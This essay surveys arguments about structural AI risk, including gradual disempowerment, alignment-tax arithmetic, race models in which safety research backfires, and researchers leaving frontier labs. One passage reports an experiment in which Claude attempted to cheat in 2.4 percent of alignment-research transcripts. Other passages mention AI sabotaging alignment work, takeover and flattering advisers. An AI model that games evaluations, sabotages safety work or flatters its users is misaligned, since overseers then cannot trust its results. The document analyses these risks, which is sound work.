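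Shulman himself said his argument weakens if AI lets small firms or small countries match the superpowers' AI or weapons before the superpowers can block them. Seth Herd's scenario, in which many people each control a self-improving AI, is such a case. After discussing it with readers, Herd added to *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that humanity could probably survive if only a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems. So he and Shulman differ mainly about how many actors there will be. Governance work that passes laws and export rules to keep that number low would strengthen Shulman's argument.

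The best reply is that honest advisers can still give bad advice. One participant in the discussion rewrote Flash War, Critch's story of two countries and a malfunctioning warning system, so that nobody lies or knowingly gambles. In this version, leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are very good at them. The systems mean well but bargain badly, and they recommend commitments to retaliate at the slightest provocation. They explain these commitments to the leaders and convince them, in good faith, that the policy is safe. Then something triggers the commitments, and either the war moves too fast for people to step in or the leaders decide their best hope is to leave the machines in charge.

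Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI powerful enough to run a nuclear arsenal should at least be able to forecast the risk of doing so. He allowed that bargaining could still break down, but thought the disaster should not come as a surprise.

The other participant was less sure. Leaders who see a system outperform people in many fields may assume that it also does so in this one, and competition gives them a reason not to check. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders judged the systems correctly, that might be only because researchers had already built realistic simulations of conflict, tools for inspecting how one AI reasons about another, and norms for settling disputes. If so, leaders would need some cooperation research before they could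 rely on their AI advisers about war.

Leaders may also ignore good advice. A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument asked Davidson why political leaders so regularly appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. Another commenter drew a comparison that Shulman had rejected, to climate change, where a broad scientific consensus has produced too little action. Shulman thought the United States and China could wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he considered it unlikely. Rivals have sometimes acted on a shared warning, as with the Montreal Protocol, but a warning alone is not enough to make them agree.

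Davidson, who agrees with Shulman on this question, also described how honest AI advisers might never reach the people who need them. In his scenario, customers prefer an AI that flatters them and their political party. Developers stop selling AIs that embarrass them by being frank about certain subjects, and governments want systems that justify their existing policies. Eventually even the developers' own staff have no honest system to consult. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still improbable. Systems have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and that truthfulness might carry over to questions people cannot check. Employees would also have strong reasons to want the truth, and a company could always run an honest model internally.

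Shulman's argument is strongest for catastrophes that would kill the leaders themselves. Davidson thought it more plausible that AI advisers would give people too little warning of a future that fell far short of its potential than of human extinction. Leaders would also have less reason to act on a warning that most citizens were slowly losing influence, since they might gain from that loss for years.

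### How much it costs to keep human values

Christiano's second argument is that companies or countries that spend resources on human welfare would lose ground to rivals only very slowly. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99 percent of their income and you save 95 percent, your share of the world will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

Simple compounding gives a smaller loss. If everyone earns the same return, each person's wealth grows at a rate proportional to their saving rate. If others save a fraction x, you save a fraction y, and the economy grows by a factor G, your share of it is multiplied by G^(y/x − 1). With x = 0.99, y = 0.95 and G = 10,000, the exponent is about −0.04 and your share is multiplied by 0.69.

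| Your saving rate (others save 99%) | Share you keep after 10,000-fold growth | Growth in your own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 91% | 9,100-fold |
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 80% | 17% | 1,700-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |

To get Christiano's figure of one half, you would have to save about 91.5 percent, or the economy would have to grow about 28-million-fold. His error makes his case look weaker than it is. But the last row shows how much the result depends on the size of the cost. Someone who gives up half their income to keep human values still becomes 105 times richer but ends with almost no influence in the world.

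Whether that matters depends on the dangers a small share exposes you to. Christiano thought the most obvious ways competition could do harm were insecure property rights, a race to claim resources in space, or war between blocs that save more and blocs that save less. Without these, a 105-fold increase in wealth is hardly a disaster. He noted that ordinary taxes already move far more from high savers to low savers than a gap of this size would move the other way. The loss from war is even larger than the loss from competing with low-tax countries. If war is the main danger, the urgent question is which agreements would prevent it, and he said people should be discussing them.

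"Slowly" here means relative to economic growth, not in years. At 3 percent a year, an economy takes about three centuries to grow 10,000-fold. If AI made it double every year, the same growth would take a little over 13 years. With each doubling, the person who saves 95 percent loses about 3 percent of their share, and the person who saves half loses about 29 percent. A loss that looks harmless over three centuries could become a political problem within ten years in a very fast-growing economy, before institutions had time to adjust.

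The table is also based on a cost that stays a fixed fraction of income, which is too pessimistic for basic needs. People will not eat 10,000 times as much food in an economy 10,000 times larger. If keeping people safe and well costs a fixed amount, equal at first to 49 percent of income on top of the 1 percent that everyone consumes, the owner's share never falls below about half. With a fixed cost that starts at 4 percent, the share never falls below about 96 percent. About half of the eventual loss comes during the first doubling of the economy, while the cost is still large compared with income.

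In his reply, Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. He worried about this early period, when entities that aim only to acquire more resources would pull ahead while people were still failing to bargain with each other. He imagined two cultures, A and B, which both have advanced AI and want to preserve human values. A group within A cares only about efficiency, and its influence grows too gradually to alarm the leaders of either culture. The group makes A more productive, for instance through fully automated companies, until A threatens B. By then A's leaders can no longer rein the group in, and B copies it to keep up. In the end, the people who run the efficient parts of both cultures also lose control or give it up, even though every AI in the story does what its owners want.

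Christiano asked why the efficient group would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can invest just as hard and spend the money later. Critch replied that the easiest way to gain influence is often to invest in or copy the efficient group. He added that such groups would deal with each other easily because they share a simple goal. Here he drew on the AI risk writer Wei Dai, who had suggested that people with unified values coordinate better than people with mixed ones.

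Christiano tested the idea on a case where the United States and China both make widgets. Critch's story requires the two widget industries to cooperate with each other better than the two countries do. But an American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese firms would lose money, and the market would select against it. Selling the know-how at the highest price would benefit both the firm and the United States. Critch answered that highly automated companies could negotiate faster and more creatively, so two monopolies might well agree to charge each other less. The exchange ended there. Christiano's objection is more specific than Critch's answer, and Critch never described a form of cooperation that would reliably favor the groups he feared.

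Critch has a better case if the main disadvantage is delay. A company that has people review its AI's decisions does not consume more than its rivals, but it acts more slowly. If the reviews halve its growth rate, the formula gives the same result as the bottom row of the table, about 1 percent of its former share. The board faced this choice when it cancelled its meetings. Christiano answered that the company loses ground only because its AI needs reviewing. He thought that, once researchers had solved single-system alignment, the remaining disadvantage of keeping human values would be too small to matter, so work on alignment was the easiest way to reduce it.

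By contrast, a coauthor of the gradual disempowerment paper that Davidson was criticizing predicts severe trade-offs between safety and performance, so that competition will prevent companies from adopting a solution even after somebody has found one. Both predictions concern the size of the alignment tax in the first years of a fast-growing economy, when a high tax does the most damage. If the tax is likely to be high, research that lowers it and agreements that make every competitor accept it are both more valuable.

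### Leaving cooperation research to aligned systems

Kosoy reached the same conclusion by a different route, starting with a clearer version of Critch's case. Any method of aligning an AI makes it perform somewhat worse. In a competitive market, companies with uncooperative systems have to drop the safeguards or go out of business. Cooperative systems could strike deals that let all the companies keep their safeguards, and companies would want such systems because the deals are profitable. Researchers who worked out how to build them could therefore prevent a catastrophe, and governments would only have to restrain the few owners who irrationally refused.

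Kosoy then pointed out a weakness, which is that a company with an aligned but uncooperative system could ask it to design a cooperative one. The system would also have an incentive to make itself cooperative if it thought there was even a small chance that its peers would do the same. Kosoy wrote that cooperation plausibly reduces to the problem of aligning single systems, but that the question needed much more research.

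Shulman agreed that aligned systems could do the technical work on multi-agent learning once they were smart enough. He added that the more important coordination problems seem to arise earlier, among people still developing the technology. His argument therefore supports leaving algorithms for groups of machines until later while starting on treaties and regulation now.

Christiano similarly thought that improving coordination among existing people and institutions was generally more valuable than research on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice, two fields Critch had reviewed in 2020. Critch replied that technical ideas can help human institutions too, and gave the example of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreements automatically.

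In 2021 nobody could check whether AI systems would be able to do safety research. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment in which Claude tried to repair ten kinds of alignment failure, one at a time. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, trained a model, tested it on public benchmarks, and then repeated the process. Its score was the share of the "safety gap" it closed, meaning how far the trained model moved toward a perfect result on several benchmarks. The researchers excluded methods that made the model less capable and did not let Claude pass its own behavior directly to the model. A second AI read every proposed method before Claude could run it.

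Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. Its best methods also worked on benchmarks it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had practiced on. For deception, it closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for six experienced researchers working under the same rules. Those averages overstate Claude's advantage. Its best method beat the best human proposal by only about a fifth, and the 28 people in the study had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run on deception.

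In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that model's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65 percent of the gap, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent. The winning solution used just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic estimates that it was about 15,000 times as efficient as the company's usual procedure.

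These results support part of Kosoy's argument. A weaker system improved a stronger one without reducing its measured capabilities, which is some evidence that the alignment tax can be low. But benchmarks only approximate real-world behavior and miss rare or new failures, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also found attempts to cheat in 39 of roughly 1,600 transcripts (2.4 percent). They think they caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, and they warn that future models may not reveal it.

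The experiment provides very little evidence about bargaining. The failures Anthropic names, such as deception, flattery, privacy violations and reward hacking (getting a high score by a trick), are faults of one model, and each has benchmarks with a perfect score. A division of gains between two governments has no perfect score, because each government would grade it differently. The result also depends on the other side, which can change its tactics in response to yours. Claude mostly refined published methods, and 98 percent of its proposals for reducing flattery used a single known technique. Research on agreements between rival AI systems has fewer proven techniques to refine.

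Davidson gives an example of a problem that an aligned researcher would have to solve. Before one country's AI can trust a promise made by another's, it has to inspect the other's training data and code for hidden instructions. The second country refuses, because the inspecting AI might report what it learns to its own government. The inspector would itself have to be verified, by a system that also needs verifying. A clever AI might find a way around this, but it would need access, which the two governments control.

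A fair test of Kosoy's proposal would give agents to principals with conflicting interests, ask the agents to design a way of making commitments, and then try the design on parties who had no part in creating it. Existing experiments on groups of agents mostly study how the agents behave, not how well they do research for rival principals.

Critch had a more basic objection to waiting. He granted that a very well-aligned system able to modify itself might make itself more transparent and fair, because its users need it to fit into society, but he did not want to depend on that. He preferred to build systems that fit in from the start, and he thought this necessary to get existential risk below about 3 percent or 1 percent.

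The Anthropic experiment can even be used to argue against putting alignment first. If AI agents can close most of a measurable gap in a weekend, an additional human researcher adds less to alignment work on published benchmarks than before. People could then move to problems that have no such measure. Some of those are in alignment, including faults that a model hides from its testers, and some are in bargaining and law. The experiment doesn't show which of these problems should come first.

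Personal fit may matter more than any of this. One reader who compared Critch's and Christiano's stories guessed that alignment was the more valuable field for technical research at the time. The same reader thought this difference was minor compared with which subject a person found more interesting, and Critch emphatically agreed.

### Dealing with slow harms as they appear

Davidson argues that people should put off work on gradual disempowerment. It would unfold over years, so people could watch it happen, understand it far better than they do today and use powerful AI to respond. If it threatened every human, everyone would have a strong reason to help. Work on AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups is urgent because, by the time people can see that an AI is about to seize power or that a small group is about to use AI for a coup, it may be too late to stop them, and the AI or the group will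 fight back.

He also doubts that the conditions for it would last. AI that seeks power would be an ordinary takeover risk, and very well-aligned AI would serve people's interests, so the distinctive danger comes from systems in between. But over the years that the process takes, developers would ask millions of superintelligent systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, to improve alignment. Systems aligned well enough to make progress would soon make further progress. The others would either be sabotaging the work, which is the takeover risk again, or failing in ways that people would probably notice.

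Davidson expects people to keep enough power to respond because they will still own capital. Even if nobody can earn a wage, income will flow to capital's owners, and superhuman AI can invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned wages, competition among copies would push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything left over. Rich humans would then decide which films, news and ideas succeed by choosing what to pay for. Davidson accepts that power might well end up with a small number of them.

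Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, denied that the threat depends on bad alignment in the ordinary sense. He was assuming systems that do what their developers want and approve of, and that resolve conflicts among those wants tolerably well. Davidson understood this assumption but still disagreed, replying that with such systems he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

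Kulveit's objections concern how much a person can do with formal power. Income from capital depends on a state that enforces property rights. Davidson asked why people would rely on the state more than they already do. A defender of the paper answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If almost everyone lives on dividends or benefits, they are in the same position as the pensioner.

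Money can also go to people in name only. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that collected customs for the king from about the 13th century. The king then had a large say in what they charged and could spend the proceeds, but the present king has almost no such power. Kulveit expects governments to align their AI systems with the institutions the systems serve, so that the people nominally in charge come to sign whatever the systems propose. Aligning the systems with one person instead, such as a president, would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee their loss of control and change the systems' goals.

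A reader objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I opposed Parliament and was executed. Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and after the French executed Louis XVI, British kings gave up their remaining powers when asked. The reader concluded that the history resembles a violent AI takeover more than a gradual one. The history is also a problem for Davidson, because several of those kings saw what was happening, had armies and fortunes, and resisted in time, but still lost. However, unlike the AI systems in his scenario, their opponents wanted power.

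Culture creates a similar difficulty. Davidson treats people's preferences as a check on what AI produces, but Kulveit pointed out that culture forms those preferences. He said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence American political debate on Twitter and the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. A defender of the paper replied that the owners would be shareholders in companies that compete to make the most addictive posts, as some people already do.

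This matters for the choice to wait, because people will need their economic power, their votes and their judgment to respond. One of the paper's coauthors complained that Davidson had treated the three separately, when losses in one can speed up losses in the others. The coauthor most feared that people would come to believe it is good to hand over power to AI as fast as possible, and so would see nothing to respond to. Davidson granted that ordinary economic competition could push culture in this direction even if people stayed rich, but he did not think this was likely to end up disempowering everyone.

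The same coauthor described a bargain that a leader might knowingly accept, in which the leader stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and then his AI takes over his domain and does as it pleases. Each leader who accepts gains an advantage now, which puts pressure on the others to accept too, including those who care about what happens later. The coauthor thinks the AI race already works this way. If so, some of the harm is under way, and seeing it has not been enough to make people stop it.

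Waiting does the least harm when people will understand the problem much better later and will lose little leverage in the meantime. The first condition probably holds for the details of an automated economy. The second is doubtful, because people could lose leverage once their labor is no longer needed. A defender of the paper observed that even very bad governments have mostly avoided starving or killing a large part of their population while they needed its labor. Davidson himself suggests a safeguard in which the state uses taxes on AI to give every citizen some capital, requires them to invest it and lets them spend only the interest. Citizens would have a better chance of winning such a law while employers and governments still need them to work.

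## The case that alignment work can raise structural risk

Under competition, better-aligned systems can make a catastrophe more likely. Companies and governments decide how many systems to deploy, and how much to trust them with, partly by how well the systems behave, so better behavior can lead to so much extra use that the total danger grows. The arguments for putting alignment first depend on the assumption that better alignment lowers this risk.

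Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each time someone deploys it, so its developer risks only one deployment. Researchers then cut the chance to 1 percent. The system now looks good enough to sell widely and rivals are selling theirs, so the developer deploys it 20 times. The chance of at least one disaster is now 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent, up from 10 percent. If the researchers had cut the chance to 0.1 percent, 20 deployments would carry a total risk of about 2 percent.

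| Chance of disaster per deployment | Deployments | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 1% | 5 | 5% |
| 1% | 20 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18% |

Roughly, total risk rises when the number of deployments grows by a larger factor than the chance of disaster per deployment falls. If that chance falls to 1 percent, the developer could make ten deployments and still run slightly less risk than at the start. At 0.1 percent, it could make 105.

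The example treats the deployments as independent. If all 20 are copies of one model with the same possible hidden flaw, they will tend to fail together or not at all, and the total risk stays closer to 1 percent. Some of the extra deployments may also replace a rival's more dangerous system. The argument therefore holds only if safety improvements greatly increase deployment and the new uses add danger of their own.

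### The ditch of danger

David Krueger, who holds the structural premise in its broad form, describes the same pattern in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* and calls it the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is not very useful. As alignment improves, the system starts to do valuable work, which creates a huge incentive to deploy it before it is trustworthy. It still makes mistakes, and nobody understands how it works.

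Krueger blames the gap between the risk developers take themselves and the risk they impose on everyone else. He imagines a developer who could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but the developer's own risk of dying is only one in a million. Krueger would like to think he would refuse, but he expects that if such systems exist, we will probably all die quickly, because many people will be in a position to accept.

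He also objects to the term "alignment tax", because it suggests that a developer can pay the tax and then own an aligned system. In his view, much of the extra work is assurance, meaning finding out whether a system is safe. People in an organization may need weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do, while an AI could act on it in milliseconds. A better-behaved system doesn't shorten those weeks, and it may make them harder to justify to a manager who sees rivals skipping them.

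Krueger's argument counts against partial progress on alignment, especially if developers stay at that stage for years, but not against research that gets past it. Someone who thinks researchers could get past it quickly might want to fund them more generously. Krueger instead wants much more technical work that supports governance, and he thinks humanity may have to do without AI to a significant extent for a long time.

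In 2024, Andrew Critch extended the argument to every technical field. He wrote that no advance in AI safety is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. An AI that obeys its user will help that user build a dangerous AI, for instance by writing the code. Critch remarked that this was once considered science fiction but had become standard practice. Companies almost immediately adopt methods for making AI do what people want, to release products sooner and to build better tools for their own developers. Critch concluded that advances in alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer.

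Critch did not say this is always bad. If developers invent powerful AI later, they may have a lot of computing hardware ready for it, and it could then improve abruptly. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public come to grips with what was happening. He advised researchers to work out how people will use their results, and admitted he had no simple rule for doing so.

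One reader accepted that an obedient AI could destroy the world but still thought research on obedience was worth doing. The reader argued that if people are much more likely to die because nobody can specify an AI's goals properly than because an AI obeys the wrong group, such research helps on average, even if it also speeds things up. This is a good reply to anyone who reads Critch as condemning alignment work, but it is weaker for someone who grants the structural premise and so already thinks most of the danger remains when systems obey. Another reader complained that few researchers believe their work is safe in all circumstances, and that most claim only that it probably helps in the world as it is.

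### A race in which safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the argument mathematically. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon, that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

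In every period, the states also choose at the same time whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys can use the newest, most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The newest version is more likely to win the race, but it has a chance δ0 of causing a disaster at each attempt. A version one step behind has a smaller chance, δ1. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it causes no disaster and wins.

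Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner of the race loses nothing and the other state loses e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between them. So both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, but each may risk a disaster to avoid losing.

In one example, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, enmity is 0.3 and the older version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. If δ0 is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy the newest version they can build. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold back. Above about 20 percent, the leader can hold back too, and if the other state catches up, both use the older, safer version. Research that lowers δ0 from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes each use of the newest version safer but also leads both states to always deploy it. Stafford and colleagues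 call this risk compensation.

The same settings give the total risk for two states that are tied at level 2.

| Chance of disaster with the newest version (δ0) | Total risk if enmity is 0.3 | Total risk if enmity is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 9% |
| 30% | 9% | 32% |
| 22% | 9% | 23% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 8% | 8% | 8% |

When enmity is 0.3, the states can both stay with the older version as long as δ0 is above roughly 21 percent. Just below that point, each gains by switching to the newest version whatever the other does, and the total risk jumps from 9 percent to about 22 percent. Further research then lowers the risk, but δ0 has to fall to about 8 percent before the total risk is back to 9 percent.

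When enmity is 0.6, the states switch to the newest version once δ0 falls to about 34 percent, so every improvement below that helps. Cutting δ0 from 22 to 20 percent slightly lowers the total risk between the bitter rivals but more than doubles it between the moderately hostile states. This contradicts the natural guess that safety research would backfire most in the fiercest competition.

Stafford and colleagues prove that a tied race has such a jump if the older version carries little enough risk and works neither too well nor too badly. Total risk rises with δ0 up to a threshold, where it drops to a lower, constant level. They obtain similar results for races with more than two states and for a technology that never becomes completely safe.

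Reducing enmity, by contrast, never raises the total risk in their model. This favors diplomacy, although Stafford and colleagues do not compare the costs of diplomacy and safety research. They suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to hold back safety results until they would reduce the danger substantially, or to work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead. Their example is fully autonomous weapons. In 2022 they wrote that the major powers had refrained from fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, and that a partial improvement might persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to field.

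The calculation assumes that both states know δ0. A government that wrongly believes its newest weapon is safe will use it anyway, so research that makes the weapon safer doesn't remove any restraint. The model also assumes that each state knows its rival's level exactly. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption. Nobody has measured δ0 or e for any real AI system. Still, the model shows that the harm can happen even between rational states that both want to avoid a disaster, and that small improvements are the most likely to cause it.

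### Which problems hold a release back

Wei Dai's version of the argument, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), depends on which problems leaders understand. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow its deployment, while the problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they will probably deploy the AI or allow its deployment anyway.

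Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai thinks such work has low or even negative expected value, as does work on making AI more capable. Explaining an illegible problem to decision makers does not have this drawback, and Dai ranks it above trying to solve either kind of problem. Once researchers have made everyone aware of a problem, however, solving it may do harm if other problems are still illegible, so Dai would like them to move on.

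Dai's list of neglected problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes several structural ones, such as the difficulty of winning an AI race while observing safety limits, and the concentration of power that could follow if AI makes coordination much easier. If structural dynamics cause most of the risk and decision makers overlook problems like these, they are missing most of the danger, and faster deployment brings it closer.

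Dai describes a counterargument by Paul Christiano that researchers may have to solve legible problems first to learn how to solve the illegible ones. For example, practice in aligning today's models might be necessary for aligning systems that people can no longer supervise. Dai responded by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on. This does not refute Christiano's point, because a field needs to learn from experiments, and experiments require problems that somebody can define.

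Another reader worried less about speed and more that the methods people use on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse. That reader's main example was training a model on human ratings of its answers.

Dai's argument is weakest in assuming that leaders will hold back a system when they see an unsolved problem. A commenter pointed out that in 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. If leaders deploy regardless, solving a legible problem doesn't speed up deployment and just makes the deployed system safer. But explaining problems to those leaders, which is Dai's alternative, would then do little good either, so the objection weakens that alternative as much as the case against ordinary alignment work.

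There is also evidence that known dangers delay releases. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable models. According to the report, people inside both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Research that removed those worries would probably lead to a release, which is the response Dai and Krueger fear. Internal use continues in the meantime, and a company that uses its best model to build the next one is still competing.

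The cases suggest that the response differs from one model to another. A developer that already sells a system widely has little restraint left to give up, so making that system safer is likely to reduce the total danger. The argument that alignment work raises risk applies best to a system its developer is withholding.

### Safety work inside frontier companies

The argument bears on whether safety researchers should stay at the companies that build the most capable models. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked them to leave. He wrote that safety efforts at the companies do not slow the race enough because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, companies are most likely to keep the safety work that helps them ship models.

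Bengio was careful not to condemn those who remain, acknowledging that they have far more information and resources than the public to bring about change. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many safety researchers want to do right by the world but feel that their companies are trapped. In their view, if the companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if the companies go on, they may take part in enormous harm.

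*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a similar defense from company leaders, that they cannot stop the race but can take part more safely than their competitors. Nate Soares, the researcher who posts as So8res, does not claim to know whether this makes it moral to build superintelligence, but argues that anyone who relies on the excuse has an even greater duty to change the circumstances.

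A more hopeful reason to work inside a company is the chance to shape the model itself. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the document that sets it out. He thought this might be the most useful thing he could do about AI risk, although he considered the danger substantial and supported restraint in building more capable systems. Dai felt bad about the news without knowing why, and trying to understand his reaction led him to the argument about legible problems. He had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, and realized he wanted them to work on problems that decision makers could not yet see. He accepted that someone inside Anthropic could do this too, by making illegible problems clear to its employees, and hoped Carlsmith would.

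The claim that others would replace safety researchers who resign is a weaker argument for staying than it seems. If a replacement would do the job about as well, it matters little whether a researcher stays or leaves. The arguments for leaving and for staying both depend on safety researchers being hard to replace, and the effect of resigning then depends on how the company responds. If it delays the release until someone has done the missing work, Bengio's advice to resign does more good. If it releases the model without that work, which is more likely the closer the race, the resignations lead to a less safe model at about the same date.

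Resignations can also inform the public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years on the early training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention in the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

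The surge came partly from people who had not resigned. Nolan (2026) observes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there. Antonin (2026) quotes him in *Good people refuse to do bad things* as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Giving up a job shows conviction, and agreement from a colleague who still sees the work makes the warning harder to dismiss as a grievance.

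How freely insiders can speak is in dispute. Three former safety researchers say OpenAI fired them over safety warnings, which the company denies (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). David Robinson, another member of OpenAI's safety staff, resigned and then argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). If a company does punish warnings, its safety staff have less influence than people who argue for staying assume.

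In December 2026 another former Anthropic employee, Shaya Zarkesh, objected to the very idea of a safer competitor. In an open letter summarized in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), he says Anthropic believes it must stay ahead of other developers because only it will take the right precautions, and he argues that this belief has sped up the race and made cooperation harder. His argument fits the structural premise well because it doesn't assume that anyone at Anthropic is insincere. Every company that considers itself the most responsible has the same reason to stay ahead, though only one of them can be ahead.

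Krueger's argument also applies to researchers who leave the AI companies. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he invited the people he addressed to join organizations like it. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work. If LawZero succeeds, other developers could adopt its methods and deploy their own systems more widely. Because it is independent, LawZero need not release a product to please shareholders, but it cannot control how competitors use what it publishes. Benton chose to join METR, an independent organization that assesses the risks of AI systems. He wants outsiders to see what is happening at the frontier because he doubts there will be political will to restrain AI development while only the companies can see it.

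### Telling kinds of alignment work apart

Alignment projects can differ in how dangerous they are, even though Critch refuses to name a safe field. Two estimates separate the better projects from the worse ones: how much a result would reduce the danger of each deployment, and how much additional deployment it would cause.

| Kind of work | Effect on the danger of each deployment | Effect on how much companies deploy |
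|---|---|---|
| Making a system follow instructions and avoid mistakes that customers notice | Lowers it for ordinary failures | Raises it, because more customers want the product |
| Removing faults that appear only outside tests | Lowers it, possibly by a lot | Small, unless the fault is what keeps the system from release |
| Testing for dangerous behavior and demonstrating it | None until somebody acts on the result | Lowers it after a bad result, may raise it after a good one |
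| Making human review faster | Lowers it if people stay in charge | Raises it somewhat |
| Making a weaker system safer | Lowers it for that system | Can draw users away from a stronger, more dangerous one |

The argument applies most strongly to alignment work that makes products usable. This work fixes the failures that put customers off, which are seldom the ones that could cause a catastrophe. Companies also pay for it already, so an outside donor adds little. Someone who accepts the structural premise therefore has two reasons to avoid it, and the second holds even if the work hardly affects deployment.

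Removing hidden faults adds much less to structural risk, because customers do not notice these faults and fixing them does little for sales. The exception is a fault that the company's leaders know about and that is keeping a powerful model off the market. The size of the improvement then matters a great deal, as it does in the race between two states, because a method that mostly works might be enough to get the model released without making it safe.

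Research that shows when a system is unsafe looks like the best choice under this test, because a bad result gives a company or a regulator a reason to wait. One reader of Critch's 2024 essay made this case for tests of dangerous capabilities and for public demonstrations, such as stripping the safeguards from Meta's Llama models. Another replied that the benefit came from publication, and that a company that kept the same research to itself could use it to get around safeguards.

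A test can also do harm when a dangerous system passes it, because the developer gains an argument for deploying the system and a regulator may find it harder to object. Suppose a company would release 10 percent of its systems without a test, but with one would release 90 percent of those that pass and none that fail. The test is worth having only if it catches enough dangerous systems to make up for the extra releases. If 20 percent of the company's systems are dangerous, and the test catches half of them and passes all the safe ones, dangerous releases rise from 2 percent of all its systems to 9 percent. With a test that catches 95 percent of dangerous systems, they fall to 0.9 percent. Evaluators therefore do more good if they report how much their tests could miss and set the conditions for release before anyone knows the result.

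## The case that alignment is necessary but not sufficient

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of the future even if evaluators caught every dangerous system, and companies and governments deployed only AI that did what they wanted. Institutions would need people less and less and would gradually stop serving them, without any AI system having to deceive anyone or seize power.

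### How institutions could stop needing people

The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, acknowledges in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that they also produce wars and pollution, but says that people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived over time.

Institutions behave this way partly because citizens vote and customers choose what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to function. A company needs staff, a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a religion needs people to preach it. These people can refuse, which gives them some influence even where nobody consults them.

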